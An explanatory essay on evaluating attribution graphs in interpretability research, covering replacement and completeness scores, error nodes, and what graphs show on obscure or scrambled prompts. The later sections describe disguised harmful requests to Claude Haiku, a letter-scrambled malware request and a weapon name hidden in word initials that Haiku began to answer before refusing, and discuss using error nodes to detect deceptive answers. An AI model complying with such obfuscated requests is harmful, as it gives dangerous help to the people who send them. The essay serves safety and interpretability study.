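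An example graph has one token, two features and one output. Feature F1 gets 0.9 of its input from the token and 0.1 from error. Feature F2 gets 0.8 from F1 and 0.2 from error. The output gets 0.7 from F2, 0.2 from F1 and 0.1 from error.

F2 has an influence of 0.7. F1 reaches the output directly (0.2) and through F2 (0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56), so its influence is 0.76. The token acts only through F1, so its influence is 0.76 × 0.9 = 0.684. Error nodes supply the remaining 0.316: 0.1 at the output, 0.14 at F2 and 0.076 at F1. The replacement score is therefore 0.68.

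For completeness, we need the three nodes that have inputs:

| Node | Influence | Share of input not from error | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| F2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.9 | 0.684 |
| Sum | 2.46 | | 2.144 |

The completeness score is 2.144 / 2.46, or 0.87.

Suppose that someone garbles the word, and F1 takes only 0.3 of its input from the token and 0.7 from error, while everything later in the graph stays the same. The replacement score falls to 0.76 × 0.3, or 0.23, but the completeness score only falls to 0.69, because most of the important nodes still get most of their input from features. A researcher who traced the output backward would reach an error node instead of the prompt more than three times out of four. Ameisen and colleagues say that completeness gives more "partial credit", while replacement rewards complete explanations.

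The two scores are closely related. A backward walk takes one step from each feature or output that it visits, so the sum of the influences in the table, 2.46, is the average number of steps. Call it $S$. Each walk hits an error node at most once, with probability $1 - R$. Therefore

$$C = 1 - \frac{1 - R}{S}$$

Completeness is never lower than replacement, and for a given replacement score, completeness rises with the length of the paths. In a simple chain where every node gets 10% of its input from error, completeness is 0.9 at any length, while replacement is 0.73 after three steps and 0.48 after seven.

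This helps explain a comparison that Ameisen and colleagues published for one prompt, *Examiner interviews are available via*, a stock phrase from patent correspondence that 18L completes with "telephone". A CLT with 10 million features scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while per-layer transcoders with the same number of features scored 0.78 and 0.37. The two kinds of transcoder account for almost the same share of each node's input, but per-layer transcoders need longer paths, and each additional step can lead to an error node. If both scores follow the definitions above, they imply paths of about 2.0 steps for the CLT and 2.9 for the per-layer transcoders. On a different prompt, an analogy about capitals, Ameisen and colleagues measured average path lengths of 2.3 and 3.7.

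The definition of completeness doesn't make clear which nodes count, and this can change the score. Birardi and Paulo, who took their scores from Neuronpedia, describe completeness as covering the incoming edges of "all nodes". Tokens and error nodes have no incoming edges, so a program has to skip them or give them a default value. If it computes one minus the error share for every node, it treats tokens and even error nodes as fully explained. The small graph would then score 0.91 instead of 0.87, and the garbled version 0.78 instead of 0.69. The scores for the patent prompt fit the version that skips these nodes, since the other version would mean that almost every path in the CLT graph was a single step. Anyone comparing completeness scores from two tools should check how each one treats these nodes.

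### What the scores leave out

Both scores can be high even if no one can understand the features. The original model's neurons reconstruct its MLP layers perfectly, so a graph containing all of them would have no error and would score 1 on both. That graph would be useless for most purposes, because neurons are mostly polysemantic. A high score therefore matters only if the units are understandable, which has to be checked separately.

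Such checks have problems too. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues on sparse autoencoders whose feature directions had barely moved from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations of the kind that measure how well a verbal description predicts when a feature is active.

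Even with an empty dictionary, and so no features in the graph, the replacement score would be above zero, because part of the token embeddings would reach the output directly through the residual stream and the attention heads. Zero is therefore the wrong baseline. The score with an empty dictionary would be a better one, though it probably differs from prompt to prompt.

Taking absolute values also discards the signs of contributions. Suppose a feature gets +10 from another feature and −9 from an error node, which leaves a pre-activation of 1. By absolute value, error supplies 47% of the feature's input. Ameisen and colleagues mention an alternative, setting negative edges to zero, under which error supplies none of it. But without the error node, the pre-activation would be 10 instead of 1. Signs matter most when large contributions cancel, and neither method describes those cases well.

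Both scores also treat the attention patterns as given, so neither drops when a graph fails to explain why the model attended to one word rather than another.

### Scores after pruning and grouping

Researchers look at pruned graphs, and a pruned graph has a lower score than the complete one because the removed nodes now count as error. Ameisen and colleagues show how much this matters with a prompt about a fictional organization, *The International Advanced Security Group (IA*, which the model completes with "SG":

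| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Every row uses the same model, prompt and dictionary, so a completeness score of 0.58 could come from a bad dictionary or from pruning the graph to make it easier to read. The linked graphs for the patent prompt use the default pruning, but it isn't clear whether the scores were calculated before or after pruning. Ameisen and colleagues plot average scores for dictionaries of different sizes using unpruned graphs.

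Settings also differ between studies. Hanna and Ameisen used the default thresholds of 80% for nodes and 98% for edges. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a study of how language-model agents use stored information, selected the 4,096 most influential features, then kept 80% of node influence and 95% of edge influence.

Limits like the 4,096 features matter most for long prompts. The default maximum in circuit-tracer is 7,500 feature nodes, according to the package's page on PyPI. A 75-token prompt with a hundred active features per token reaches that limit. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues describe a procedure that expands the most influential nodes first and treats unexplored nodes as errors. A long prompt might then score badly because the procedure stopped early, even if the dictionary represents the prompt well.

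Users can also choose which outputs to explain. By default, circuit-tracer explains the most likely next tokens until they add up to 95% of the probability, with a maximum of ten. When the model spreads probability across several answers, the scores reflect a mixture of them.

The simple diagrams that researchers publish, with a handful of labeled boxes, contain even less of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score theirs, because the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but boring, such as features for "this is a math problem" in an addition prompt.

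Birardi and Paulo report scores for diagrams that group features into supernodes. They used Gemma-2 (2B), the public CLT with about 2.5 million features, and the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. At their pruning threshold, the graph had 1,182 features, and their automatic method grouped 458 of these into eight supernodes. Counting only those 458 as explained gave a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A hand-annotated diagram on Neuronpedia, with 21 features in five supernodes, had a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30.

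The hand-made diagram accounts for less than a third of the influence on the output, but it can still be useful. When Birardi and Paulo used the feature groups to push the model toward "Austin" on prompts about 49 other states, they succeeded 38 times with the hand-made groups and 40 times with the automatic ones. A small set of well-chosen features can be enough to change an answer, even when it leaves out much of how the model produced that answer.

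### Scores that can't be compared

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest published scores for CLTs that I know of. It presents an open-source library for training CLTs and gives a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. This looks like a big improvement over 2025, when the scores for the patent prompt were 0.61 and 0.80.

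It might not be one. The models are different, and the evaluation gives one set of rounded values for both, without listing the prompts or the number of graphs. The only graph shown with a score is for GPT-2 on the very easy prompt *The opposite of "large" is*, and its replacement score is 0.77. The library computes its graphs with circuit-tracer rather than Anthropic's internal code, so it might also treat nodes without inputs differently.

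The CLTs from Draye and colleagues have a worse reconstruction, however. Their reported explained variance is 0.7 to 0.8, an error of 20% to 30%, which is roughly double the 11.5% for 18L. If the scores were comparable, CLTs with a worse reconstruction would be producing much better graphs. That's possible, since reconstruction error counts parts of the MLP output that don't affect the answer, but differences in models and prompts seem a more likely explanation for the higher scores.

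Draye and colleagues also tried to train for the replacement score directly. The results were unstable and noisy, so they went back to minimizing reconstruction error as a proxy. For now, developers train CLTs to reduce reconstruction error and hope that this also improves the graphs' replacement scores.

Some papers use "graph completeness" to mean different things. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to image-generating diffusion models, measures it by what remains unaccounted for after thresholding and pruning. Before pruning, features, inputs and error nodes together account for a feature's input exactly. A graph dominated by error nodes could therefore be complete in this sense.

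Other graphs have no error nodes. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) both list input tokens, active features and output logits as the nodes of their graphs. If we applied the formulas above to such a graph, both scores would be 1 because every path would have to start at a token, even though the graph would still leave out part of the computation.

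### Insight on about a quarter of prompts

The most often quoted figure is a subjective estimate. Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the CLT with 30 million features. They add that this is difficult to quantify precisely.

The 25% figure is the share of prompts on which circuit tracing succeeded, not the share of the model's computation that it explains. Even on those prompts, Lindsey and colleagues say that they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They also chose which prompts to try, presumably because they expected something interesting, and they call their published examples a biased sample, shaped by the limits of their tools.

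The other three quarters can't be read as a measure of error nodes either. A graph can also be unsatisfying because the important computation happened in attention, because the graph is too complicated to follow, or because the result depended on a feature staying inactive. Often the researchers can't tell what went wrong. For instance, they found features for planned rhyme words in about half of the poems they looked at. In the other half, the CLT may have lacked a feature for the planned word, or Haiku may not have planned ahead.

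As far as I can tell, nobody has repeated this estimate with a fixed set of prompts and a written standard for what counts as insight. Doing so for 200 prompts would take about 400 hours, since Birardi and Paulo cite an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours to read one graph. A second reader would also be needed to see whether people agree.

I think the figure is still a useful warning, because it comes from people with a strong incentive to make their method look good. But it doesn't show whether the rate on misspelled or obscure prompts would be 20% or 2%.

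### Where the test prompts come from

Almost all of these numbers come from ordinary text. To compare dictionaries, Ameisen and colleagues built graphs for 260 short snippets from the Pile, excluding its books. They kept the set small because generating graphs takes a lot of compute. Of the five examples they print, three read like patents, one looks like film dialogue and one is about a researcher's grants. The Pile contains many patents, so they are ordinary text for this purpose, even if they may seem odd to a person. Ameisen and colleagues describe the set as "pretraining-style" prompts.

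The researchers also wrote prompts by hand while developing the method, including *5 + 3 =*, *The opposite of "hot" is*, a line of Python and a French sentence about the seasons. These prompts test basic abilities and use common words, as do the Dallas prompt and the GPT-2 example about the opposite of "large".

A random sample of ordinary text contains some strange snippets, but too few to change an average much. If one snippet in a hundred were unusual in a particular way, a set of 260 would include two or three of them. If three graphs had a replacement score of 0.1 and the other 257 had 0.6, the average would be 0.594, compared with 0.6 without the three.

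Ameisen and colleagues don't give a score for their graph of the malware request in scrambled letters, the best-known example of a graph that failed on unusual text.

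## What error nodes do and do not indicate

A low replacement score on an unusual prompt shows that much of the influence on the output starts in error nodes, but not what those nodes contain. The dictionary might lack a concept that the model uses, or have the concept but represent it badly. The missing part might also be something that no list of concepts would capture. An auditor should respond differently in each case, so we need evidence to tell them apart.

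### Five readings of a large error

Suppose a prompt mentions benitoite, a rare blue gemstone, and the graph has a large error node over the last piece of the word.

The simplest explanation is that the model represents benitoite internally but the dictionary has no feature for it, as often happens with rare concepts.

Alternatively, the dictionary may have an imprecise benitoite feature. Its direction might be slightly off, or its activation might be 3 on a token where the model's own signal has a strength of 5. The difference goes into the error node.

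It is also possible that the computation isn't sparse. Sparse features suit concepts that are absent most of the time better than something the model tracks at every token using many directions at once. Some learned features are active very often. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls a feature dense if it is active on more than a tenth of tokens, and treats these features as real parts of the model. But a dictionary with a strict limit on active features has little room for them.

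The representation might also be spread over several layers. If four layers each add a quarter of the benitoite signal, a dictionary trained on one of them may have no feature that captures that layer's quarter. Cross-layer transcoders should reduce this problem, although each of their features still reads from only one layer.

Finally, the error could be harmless noise, i.e. variation that later layers ignore.

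| Reading | What it predicts | An experiment that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing feature | The error shrinks with a larger or better-matched dictionary | Train on similar text and check whether a new feature takes over the error's effect |
| Imprecise feature | The same dictionary can do better with other activation values | Keep the features and search for the activations that fit best |
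| Not sparse | Adding features barely helps, but allowing more of them to be active does | Add a small dense component to the dictionary |
| Spread over layers | Errors in neighboring layers are related, and feed features that appear later | Train a dictionary that reads several layers jointly |
| Harmless noise | The output stays the same without the error | Replace the error with its average over many prompts |

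More than one reading of an error node can be true for the same token. The graph gives some evidence about whether the error is harmless, because an error node with a large influence on the output is unlikely to be. However, large contributions with opposite signs could still cancel.

### How much of the error is predictable

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to split the error into parts. They used published SAEs for the residual streams of Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and Llama 3.1 (8B), and about 247,000 activations on text from the Pile.

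They treat an activation $x$ as a sum of $n$ sparse features, with directions $y_i$ and strengths $w_i$, plus a dense remainder $D$. The SAE has learned only the $m$ most common features, and approximates each as $\hat{w}_i \hat{y}_i$. The error is then

$$e = \sum_{i>m} w_i y_i \;+\; \sum_{i\le m}\left(w_i y_i - \hat{w}_i\hat{y}_i\right) \;+\; D$$

The first sum contains the missing features and the second the imprecision of the learned ones, which Engels and colleagues call introduced error. $D$ is whatever isn't sparse. (The paper prints the second sum with the opposite sign, which makes no difference to the argument.)

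We can't separately observe the error from missing features and the error the SAE introduces, so the researchers measured how much of the total error a linear function of the activation can predict. If an activation has a learned feature along the first axis and a missing feature along the second, a matrix that erases the first coordinate and keeps the second recovers the missing part exactly on every input. But introduced error depends on the thresholds in the SAE's encoder, which a matrix can't reproduce.

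They fitted the best matrix on 150,000 activations and tested it on the rest. According to the abstract, the matrix explains about half of the variance in the error vector, but the full results range from 15% to 72% across SAEs.

Predicting only the size of the error was easier. The abstract gives a figure of over 90%, and the full results range from 70% to 95%. Sparse features would explain why this prediction works. Suppose that two missing features have unit directions $y_1$ and $y_2$, at right angles to each other and to everything else, and that they have strengths of 2 and 3 whenever they are active. The dot product of the activation with the fixed vector $2y_1 + 3y_2$ then equals the squared length of the error: 4 when only the first feature is active, 9 when only the second is, and 13 when both are.

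A fair amount of SAE error therefore looks like features the SAE hasn't learned yet. But the matrix used to predict the error has millions of entries and no labels, so an auditor who used it would learn the direction of the missing part without learning what it represents. The predictable part of the error may also include some of the dense remainder.

The matrix appears to do more than correct for shrinkage, although the reconstructions in these SAEs are about 10% shorter than the original activations. If it only corrected for shrinkage, its prediction would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1. The measured similarity was about 0.5.

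A new SAE trained on the linearly predictable part of the error left 54% of its variance unexplained, while one trained on the unpredictable part left 59%. A language model's explanations of the features were also about five percentage points more accurate for the predictable part. Both differences suggest that the predictable part contains more unlearned features, but neither is large.

Engels and colleagues also put each part back into Gemma 2 (9B) alongside the SAE's reconstruction. Each recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to its size, which is evidence against either part being noise, at least on average.

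### Larger dictionaries fail in the same places

If most error came from missing features, larger dictionaries should gradually remove it. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, Engels and colleagues found that the linear part of the error shrank as the SAEs grew, but the nonlinear part stayed about the same size when they held sparsity fixed. In other layers the nonlinear part fell somewhat, though they had fewer SAEs to compare there.

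In layer 20 of Gemma 2 (9B), multiplying a small SAE's error on each token by the same number gave a good prediction of a larger SAE's errors on those tokens. The larger SAE's errors were smaller, but they were largest in mostly the same contexts.

If an unusual prompt is hard for today's dictionary, it will probably still be among the harder prompts for a dictionary ten times as large. However, the test used text from the Pile, so its hard contexts were the hard parts of fairly ordinary text. A concept that is absent from a small dictionary but present in a large one could still be an exception.

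The researchers also tested whether better feature activations would reduce the error. They kept each SAE's dictionary and used a slower search to find the activations. This reduced the unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but barely affected the nonlinear part. So if the nonlinear part is mostly error introduced by the SAE, choosing better activations for the same features doesn't remove it.

In one experiment, SAE reconstructions of the components that feed into layer 20 predicted between 6% and 10% of the error in that layer. These components were the residual stream one layer earlier and the latest attention and MLP outputs. Some of what looks unexplained at one point is therefore recoverable from features elsewhere in the model, although most of it isn't.

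The full activation predicted the size of the error much better than the token's identity, the activation's length or the model's loss (how badly it predicted the text) did. In the first few layers, though, token identity did better than the activation. Except perhaps in those layers, a large error depends on the context and isn't simply a sign that the word is rare or that the model predicted the text badly.

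All of this depends on activations being built roughly as the formula describes. To check their method, the researchers built artificial activations from an SAE's own features and added known amounts of noise. Their estimates followed the added noise closely, with correlations of 0.98 for the dense part and 0.90 for introduced error. When they used sums of random vectors instead, the method didn't work as expected. They suspect that random vectors lack some structure that real features have.

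The percentages also come from SAEs on the residual stream, and nothing guarantees that the same share of a transcoder's error is predictable.

### Errors compared with random changes of the same size

Engels and colleagues discuss a 2024 comparison in which Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors behave like noise. Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions and, separately, with random points. Each random point was as far from the original activation as the reconstruction was. If the SAE's errors were just noise, the two replacements should have had similar effects on the output.

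In the residual stream, the SAE reconstruction changed the next-token probabilities between 2.2 and 4.5 times as much as the random point did, depending on the layer. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.7. Both ratios compare KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

The reconstructions varied widely around these averages. Many were about as disruptive as the random points, and others were much worse. Some tokens were consistently difficult across layers, but a token's frequency did not correlate with the size of the gap. This fits the finding that context matters more than the token itself.

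Gurnee described the errors as pathological, but two later studies suggest a less alarming interpretation. Engels and colleagues report that the gap disappeared when Heimersheim and Mendel, and then Lee and Heimersheim, moved the activation in the direction of the difference between two real activations instead of in a random direction.

The choice of direction matters. A residual stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a random direction has little to do with how the model's activations normally vary, and a small step along it usually has little effect on the model's output. The difference between two real activations, for example on a sentence about cooking and one about football, is more likely to contain something that later layers use.

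SAE errors therefore seem about as damaging as other changes along directions that occur in practice, not unusually damaging. This is still evidence against treating them as harmless, since the model responds to what the SAE leaves out.

### Error nodes in a grammar task

A more detailed experiment examined error nodes in Gemma-2 (2B) on subject-verb agreement. Given prompts like *The girls that the assistants hate*, the model had to assign a higher probability to a plural verb such as "go" than to "goes". The experiment used a method related to attribution graphs, also with error nodes, in which SAEs decompose the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs at each layer.

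They measured how well a selected set of nodes works on its own, a property they call *faithfulness*. Let $m$ be how much higher the logit of the correct verb form is than that of the wrong one. Then

$$F = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(M)$ is the result for the full model, $m(C)$ is the result with every node outside the selected circuit set to its average value, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the result with all nodes set to their averages. A circuit that does as well as the full model scores 1, and one that does no better than the averages scores 0.

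For a circuit of about 1,000 nodes, mean faithfulness was 0.83. This average can be misleading because the formula can give extreme values when the model's output is uncertain. For example, if the full model scores 0.5, the empty circuit 0.3 and the selected circuit 1.1, faithfulness is (1.1 − 0.3) / (0.5 − 0.3), or 4. A few prompts like that can raise the average considerably.

The experimenters therefore kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the full model scored above 4. Mean faithfulness fell to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of the prompts and failed almost completely on most of the others. Hardly any prompt scored near the mean, so an auditor who saw only the mean would misjudge both groups.

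On this filtered set, replacing the residual-stream error nodes at the last token with their averages, except in the final two layers, reduced faithfulness to 0.13. The model's choice of verb therefore depended on something in those nodes.

They then left the error nodes at their averages and set some of the later features back to their original values:

- Restoring the single most important feature in layer 18, which represents a plural subject, did nothing.
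- Restoring the top 25 features in that layer raised faithfulness to about 0.6.
- Adding features from layer 19 brought it to between 0.8 and 0.9.
- When they covered layers 16 to 21, as few as three features were enough to repair the damage completely.

Removing error nodes from four layers at a time had the largest effect in layers 14 to 17 and little effect from layer 18 onward. Much of their effect therefore seems to come from helping to produce features that the SAEs can represent a few layers later.

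We would expect that result if the plural-subject features were spread over several layers and the early SAEs failed to capture the unfinished versions. But ordinary missing features would give the same result. Restoring later features can't distinguish between these explanations, because it would correct the output whatever information the error nodes carried. It could also hide a second route from the error nodes to the output.

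A dictionary with features shared across layers would be a better test. The experimenters tried to train one, called a crosscoder, but too many of its features were dead. Another option would be to restore the linearly predictable part of the error and the remainder separately, and see which repairs the verb. If most of the repair came from the unpredictable part, missing features would be a less convincing explanation.

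Error nodes are important in this task even though it involves common English grammar, which a dictionary trained on web text should represent well. Important error nodes therefore do not prove that a prompt is unusual.

### Error as an alarm

A standard way to detect unusual data with an autoencoder is to train it on normal examples, measure its reconstruction error on each new example, and flag those whose error exceeds a threshold. Error nodes may seem suited to the same use.

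What a large error node indicates depends on the dictionary's training data. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) trains SAEs only on activations from safe text, using about 206,000 examples per model, for language models that include GPT-oss and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4. If one of those SAEs reconstructs an activation badly, the input is probably unlike the safe examples. Dictionaries for circuit tracing usually learn from web text, which includes plenty of harmful material but is missing many kinds of harmless text. A crime novel might therefore produce less error than a recipe in an uncommon dialect.

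An alarm for unusual inputs could use feature activations instead of reconstruction error. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a method for image classifiers that calculates the average feature activations for each class, such as "dog", and flags an image if its activations differ too much from the average for its predicted class. This could catch an input that the dictionary reconstructs well but with an odd combination of features. Language models have no obvious equivalent of these classes, so the method would need some other standard of what is normal.

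*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) argues that explained variance can look better as scale increases just because the activations vary more, even while the reconstruction preserves the model's behavior less well. If so, a threshold chosen for one model may be wrong for another. The source is a personal research log, so it is fairly weak evidence.

### Predicting reasoning mistakes from graphs

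An alarm that detects a model's mistakes is more direct than one that detects strange inputs. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* tests whether attribution graphs can reveal these mistakes. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write out solutions to problems, labeled each step as correct or incorrect, and built a graph at the end of each step. They then trained a classifier to predict the label from properties of the graph, such as its density, the number of active features and the probability of the top output token.

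The paper's main text doesn't mention error nodes when it describes the graphs, but an appendix lists their total and average influence among the classifier's inputs, so the graphs evidently include them.

We can't tell how much error nodes helped the classifier, because the paper doesn't report an experiment that removed only them. On arithmetic, removing all the statistics about node influence and activation lowered the classifier's score from 92.5 to 88.3. Those statistics include the influence of error nodes, but also the activations of features and their distribution over layers.

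The score is AUROC, the chance (in percent) that the classifier rates a random incorrect step as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing gives 50. The problems were logical expressions with "true" and "false", arithmetic expressions, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems in words. These are the scores for each combination of training and test problems:

| Trained on | Tested on logic | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
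|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| GSM8K | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |
| Best method without graphs | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |

The classifier that used the graphs beat every method that used only the model's outputs or hidden states when the training and test problems were of the same type, but mostly didn't when the types differed. Two of its scores are below 50, which means it tended slightly to rate correct steps as more likely to be wrong than incorrect ones. Patterns associated with mistakes in one type of problem were associated with correct answers in another.

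Training on all three types solved most of this problem for arithmetic and GSM8K, but only because the classifier had then seen examples of each. This doesn't help with types of input that nobody anticipated, which are the ones an auditor would most want an alarm for.

Even in its best result, on arithmetic, the classifier had to flag 37% of the correct steps to catch 95% of the mistakes. Only 1.2% of the steps were wrong, so in 10,000 steps it would catch 114 of the 120 mistakes and raise about 3,660 false alarms. Roughly 3% of its warnings would be right. The researchers present the method as a scientific tool and say it takes too much computation for routine checking.

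Alarms that look for unusual graphs also have a problem. When the researchers plotted the GSM8K graphs in two dimensions, the incorrect steps formed a dense cluster inside the wider spread of correct ones. They call many of the mistakes "near misses". The plot leaves out a lot, but it suggests that a detector that flagged the strangest graphs would mostly flag correct reasoning.

The researchers traced some mistakes to features with clear meanings in the readable part of the graph. Given *(7\*((5+9)+7))*, the model worked out that 5 + 9 is 14 and then multiplied by 7 too early. A multiplication feature in the last layer was very active. When the researchers set it to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the correct answer of 147. In another problem, they corrected a mistake by strengthening a multiplication feature.

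The researchers continued training their transcoders on a million chatbot conversations, which are closer to what an instruction-tuned model normally sees. This made little difference to the classifier's scores, which rose from 70.2 to 72.0 on GSM8K and fell from 92.5 to 91.4 on arithmetic. The transcoders' coverage may still have improved in ways the classifier didn't depend on.

### What to infer from a large error

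A large, influential error node is good evidence that part of the explanation is missing, but poor evidence that the model is doing something wrong. Gemma's correct English grammar depended on error nodes, and Haiku refused the scrambled malware request even though most of the graph over that text was error. To treat error as a sign of misbehavior, researchers would have to show that it is larger when models misbehave than when they handle equally unusual prompts properly. A comparison with ordinary prompts wouldn't be enough, because it couldn't separate the effect of misbehavior from the effect of an unusual prompt.

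A large error doesn't show that the model is behaving well either. Suppose an auditor suspects that an answer is deliberately misleading but finds no feature related to deception in its graph. That absence is some reassurance if 10% of the influence on the output comes from error nodes, provided that the dictionary has such features and they work. It means very little if 70% comes from error nodes, because the relevant computation could be in those nodes, which nobody can interpret.

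## What happens on obscure, misspelled and obfuscated prompts

In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues published an example in which error nodes completely hide what the model is doing. The prompt is a malware request, which Haiku refused. Its first few words look normal, but the rest has missing, added or swapped letters and erratic capitals.

### A refusal with a hidden cause

A harmful request in plain words produces a much more informative graph, in which a reader can follow the whole path from the prompt to the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku directly how to make a weapon, the word "make" and features for the weapon together activated features for making that weapon. These led to features for dangerous requests, then to a group of features for harmful requests and refusals. That group promoted "I", the word that usually begins Haiku's refusals.

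For the scrambled request, only the end of the path is readable. Refusal-related features are active on the tokens that open the assistant's turn, but nearly all the nodes over the scrambled words are error nodes, so the trace stops there. The graph still shows which tokens and layers the influence came from and how strong it was, but not what Haiku had recognized at that point.

Several explanations of the refusal therefore remain possible. Haiku may have decoded the scrambled words and understood the request. It may have reacted to the legible opening and a few recognizable fragments. The garbling itself may also have made a refusal more likely, since people who scramble a request are often trying to hide something.

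An auditor would care which explanation is right because the explanations predict different behavior on other prompts. If Haiku refuses because the text is garbled, it should also refuse a harmless request scrambled the same way, and it might comply with a harmful request that is disguised more neatly. Researchers could check this by running the model on such prompts, without building a graph.

Whether the refusal is readable in the graph also depends on the dictionary's training data. Lindsey and colleagues found very few refusal features in dictionaries they had trained only on pretraining text. With one of those, the refusal would probably have ended up in error nodes too.

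### A word assembled from initials

Lindsey and colleagues had more success tracing Haiku's response to another disguised request. The user gave Haiku a nonsense phrase of four ordinary words whose initials spell the name of a weapon, and asked it to put the initials together and explain how to make the weapon, without thinking step by step. Haiku wrote the word and began to comply, but refused after one sentence.

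The graph for this first piece of output suggests that Haiku wrote the word correctly without first recognizing the weapon. For each word in the phrase, features for that word combined with features for taking initials, and together they promoted outputs with the right letter in the right place. These operations ran in parallel, and Haiku wrote the correct word because all of them promoted it. Haiku never combined their results into an internal representation of the weapon, so the harmful-request features had nothing to respond to until the word was written.

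One group of features associated with a letter didn't contribute to the correct word as expected. Lindsey and colleagues think Haiku's output probabilities reflect this, since the model almost always got the first three letters right but had a roughly 10% chance of getting the ending wrong.

The graphs explained less about why Haiku started to comply after writing the word, even though it no longer needed to decode anything. The graphs for the following tokens showed mostly copying and grammar, with no strong path toward a refusal. They couldn't explain why that path was missing, because attribution graphs leave out inactive features.

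The researchers looked for the answer outside the graph. On the finished word, they found two features possibly related to harmful requests or refusals, but these reached only about 30% and 10% of their peak activation on the plain request. They hypothesized that Haiku had recognized the weapon but hadn't connected it with the request for instructions. To test this, they activated a feature for making the weapon at ten times its later strength, which could make Haiku refuse immediately. Activating features for the weapon in general raised the probability of a refusal to 6% at most.

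### Whether broken words are the problem

One hypothesis about these two prompts is that familiar words and operations keep their features even in a strange combination, while broken words lose them. The initials puzzle is an odd request, but it uses common words and a common operation, taking initials, so the dictionary probably has features for both. It may lack features for combining the unusual fragments in the scrambled request.

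A rough calculation with invented frequencies shows why a dictionary would struggle here. Suppose "passwords" occurs once in 100,000 tokens, and one occurrence in 1,000 has random capitals. Nine letters allow $2^9 = 512$ patterns of capitals. If these are equally common, any one of them turns up once in

$$10^5 \times 10^3 \times 512 \approx 5.1 \times 10^{10}$$

tokens. That is 51 billion, about three times the training text of the largest Haiku CLT, and it doesn't yet allow for swapped letters. Training can't produce a separate feature for each pattern, so the dictionary would need features that respond to many variants of a word.

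Some features still activate when a word is misspelled. When Lindsey and colleagues studied how Haiku plans rhymes, they used a "green" feature that is active on the word in a variety of contexts, including misspellings. But "green" is a very common word, and an everyday misspelling usually changes a word less than the scrambling in the malware request did.

The two prompts differ in more than spelling. The graph for the initials puzzle traces a word that Haiku could produce letter by letter, while the other graph has to trace a refusal, which may depend on the meaning of the whole request. Haiku reacted sensibly to the scrambled text but didn't recognize the weapon hidden in the initials in time, so the readable graph comes from the prompt it probably understood less. Working out letters may be easier to trace than working out meaning.

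The researchers also chose the two prompts after seeing how their graphs turned out, one as a successful case study and the other to illustrate a failure, so these prompts can't settle the question.

A better experiment would scramble both prompts in small steps, starting from correct spelling. In the initials puzzle, the first letters could stay intact so the correct answer doesn't change. If broken words are the problem, the replacement score should fall for both prompts as the scrambling increases. If the puzzle's score barely changes, the difficulty of tracing a refusal would be a better explanation.

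### Known and unknown names

Lindsey and colleagues tested Haiku on a name that was obscure but not misspelled, "Michael Batkin". When they asked which sport he plays, Haiku replied that it couldn't find a record of such a person. When they dropped the chat format and gave it only the start of a sentence to complete, it made up an answer (pickleball).

In the graph for the chat version, features related to sports push Haiku to name a sport, but a stronger group of "can't answer" features makes it apologize. The "can't answer" group seems to be on by default, because features that are generally active in chats feed into it. It also gets input from features for unfamiliar names, which respond to the pieces of "Michael Batkin" and to a general feature for first names.

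When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate other features that represent known people and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku replies "Basketball".

Most of the interventions supported this explanation. When the researchers activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan question, it sometimes gave uncertain replies such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make it decline the Jordan question. As in other experiments on Haiku, the interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activations.

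The Batkin graph is weak evidence that circuit tracing can handle obscure people. Haiku apparently has learned no facts about Batkin, so the dictionary needs only general features for names and for declining to answer, not a feature for him. A much harder test would be a minor athlete whom Haiku has learned facts about but who has no feature in the dictionary. The graph might show that Haiku recognized the name, while error nodes contained the facts it recalled.

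The researchers also tested Haiku on a person it has some information about, but not enough. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he didn't write. Several of the known-answer and known-person features from the Jordan question were active, though more weakly. When the researchers suppressed these features substantially, Haiku declined to answer. It declined without any intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the paper's authors.

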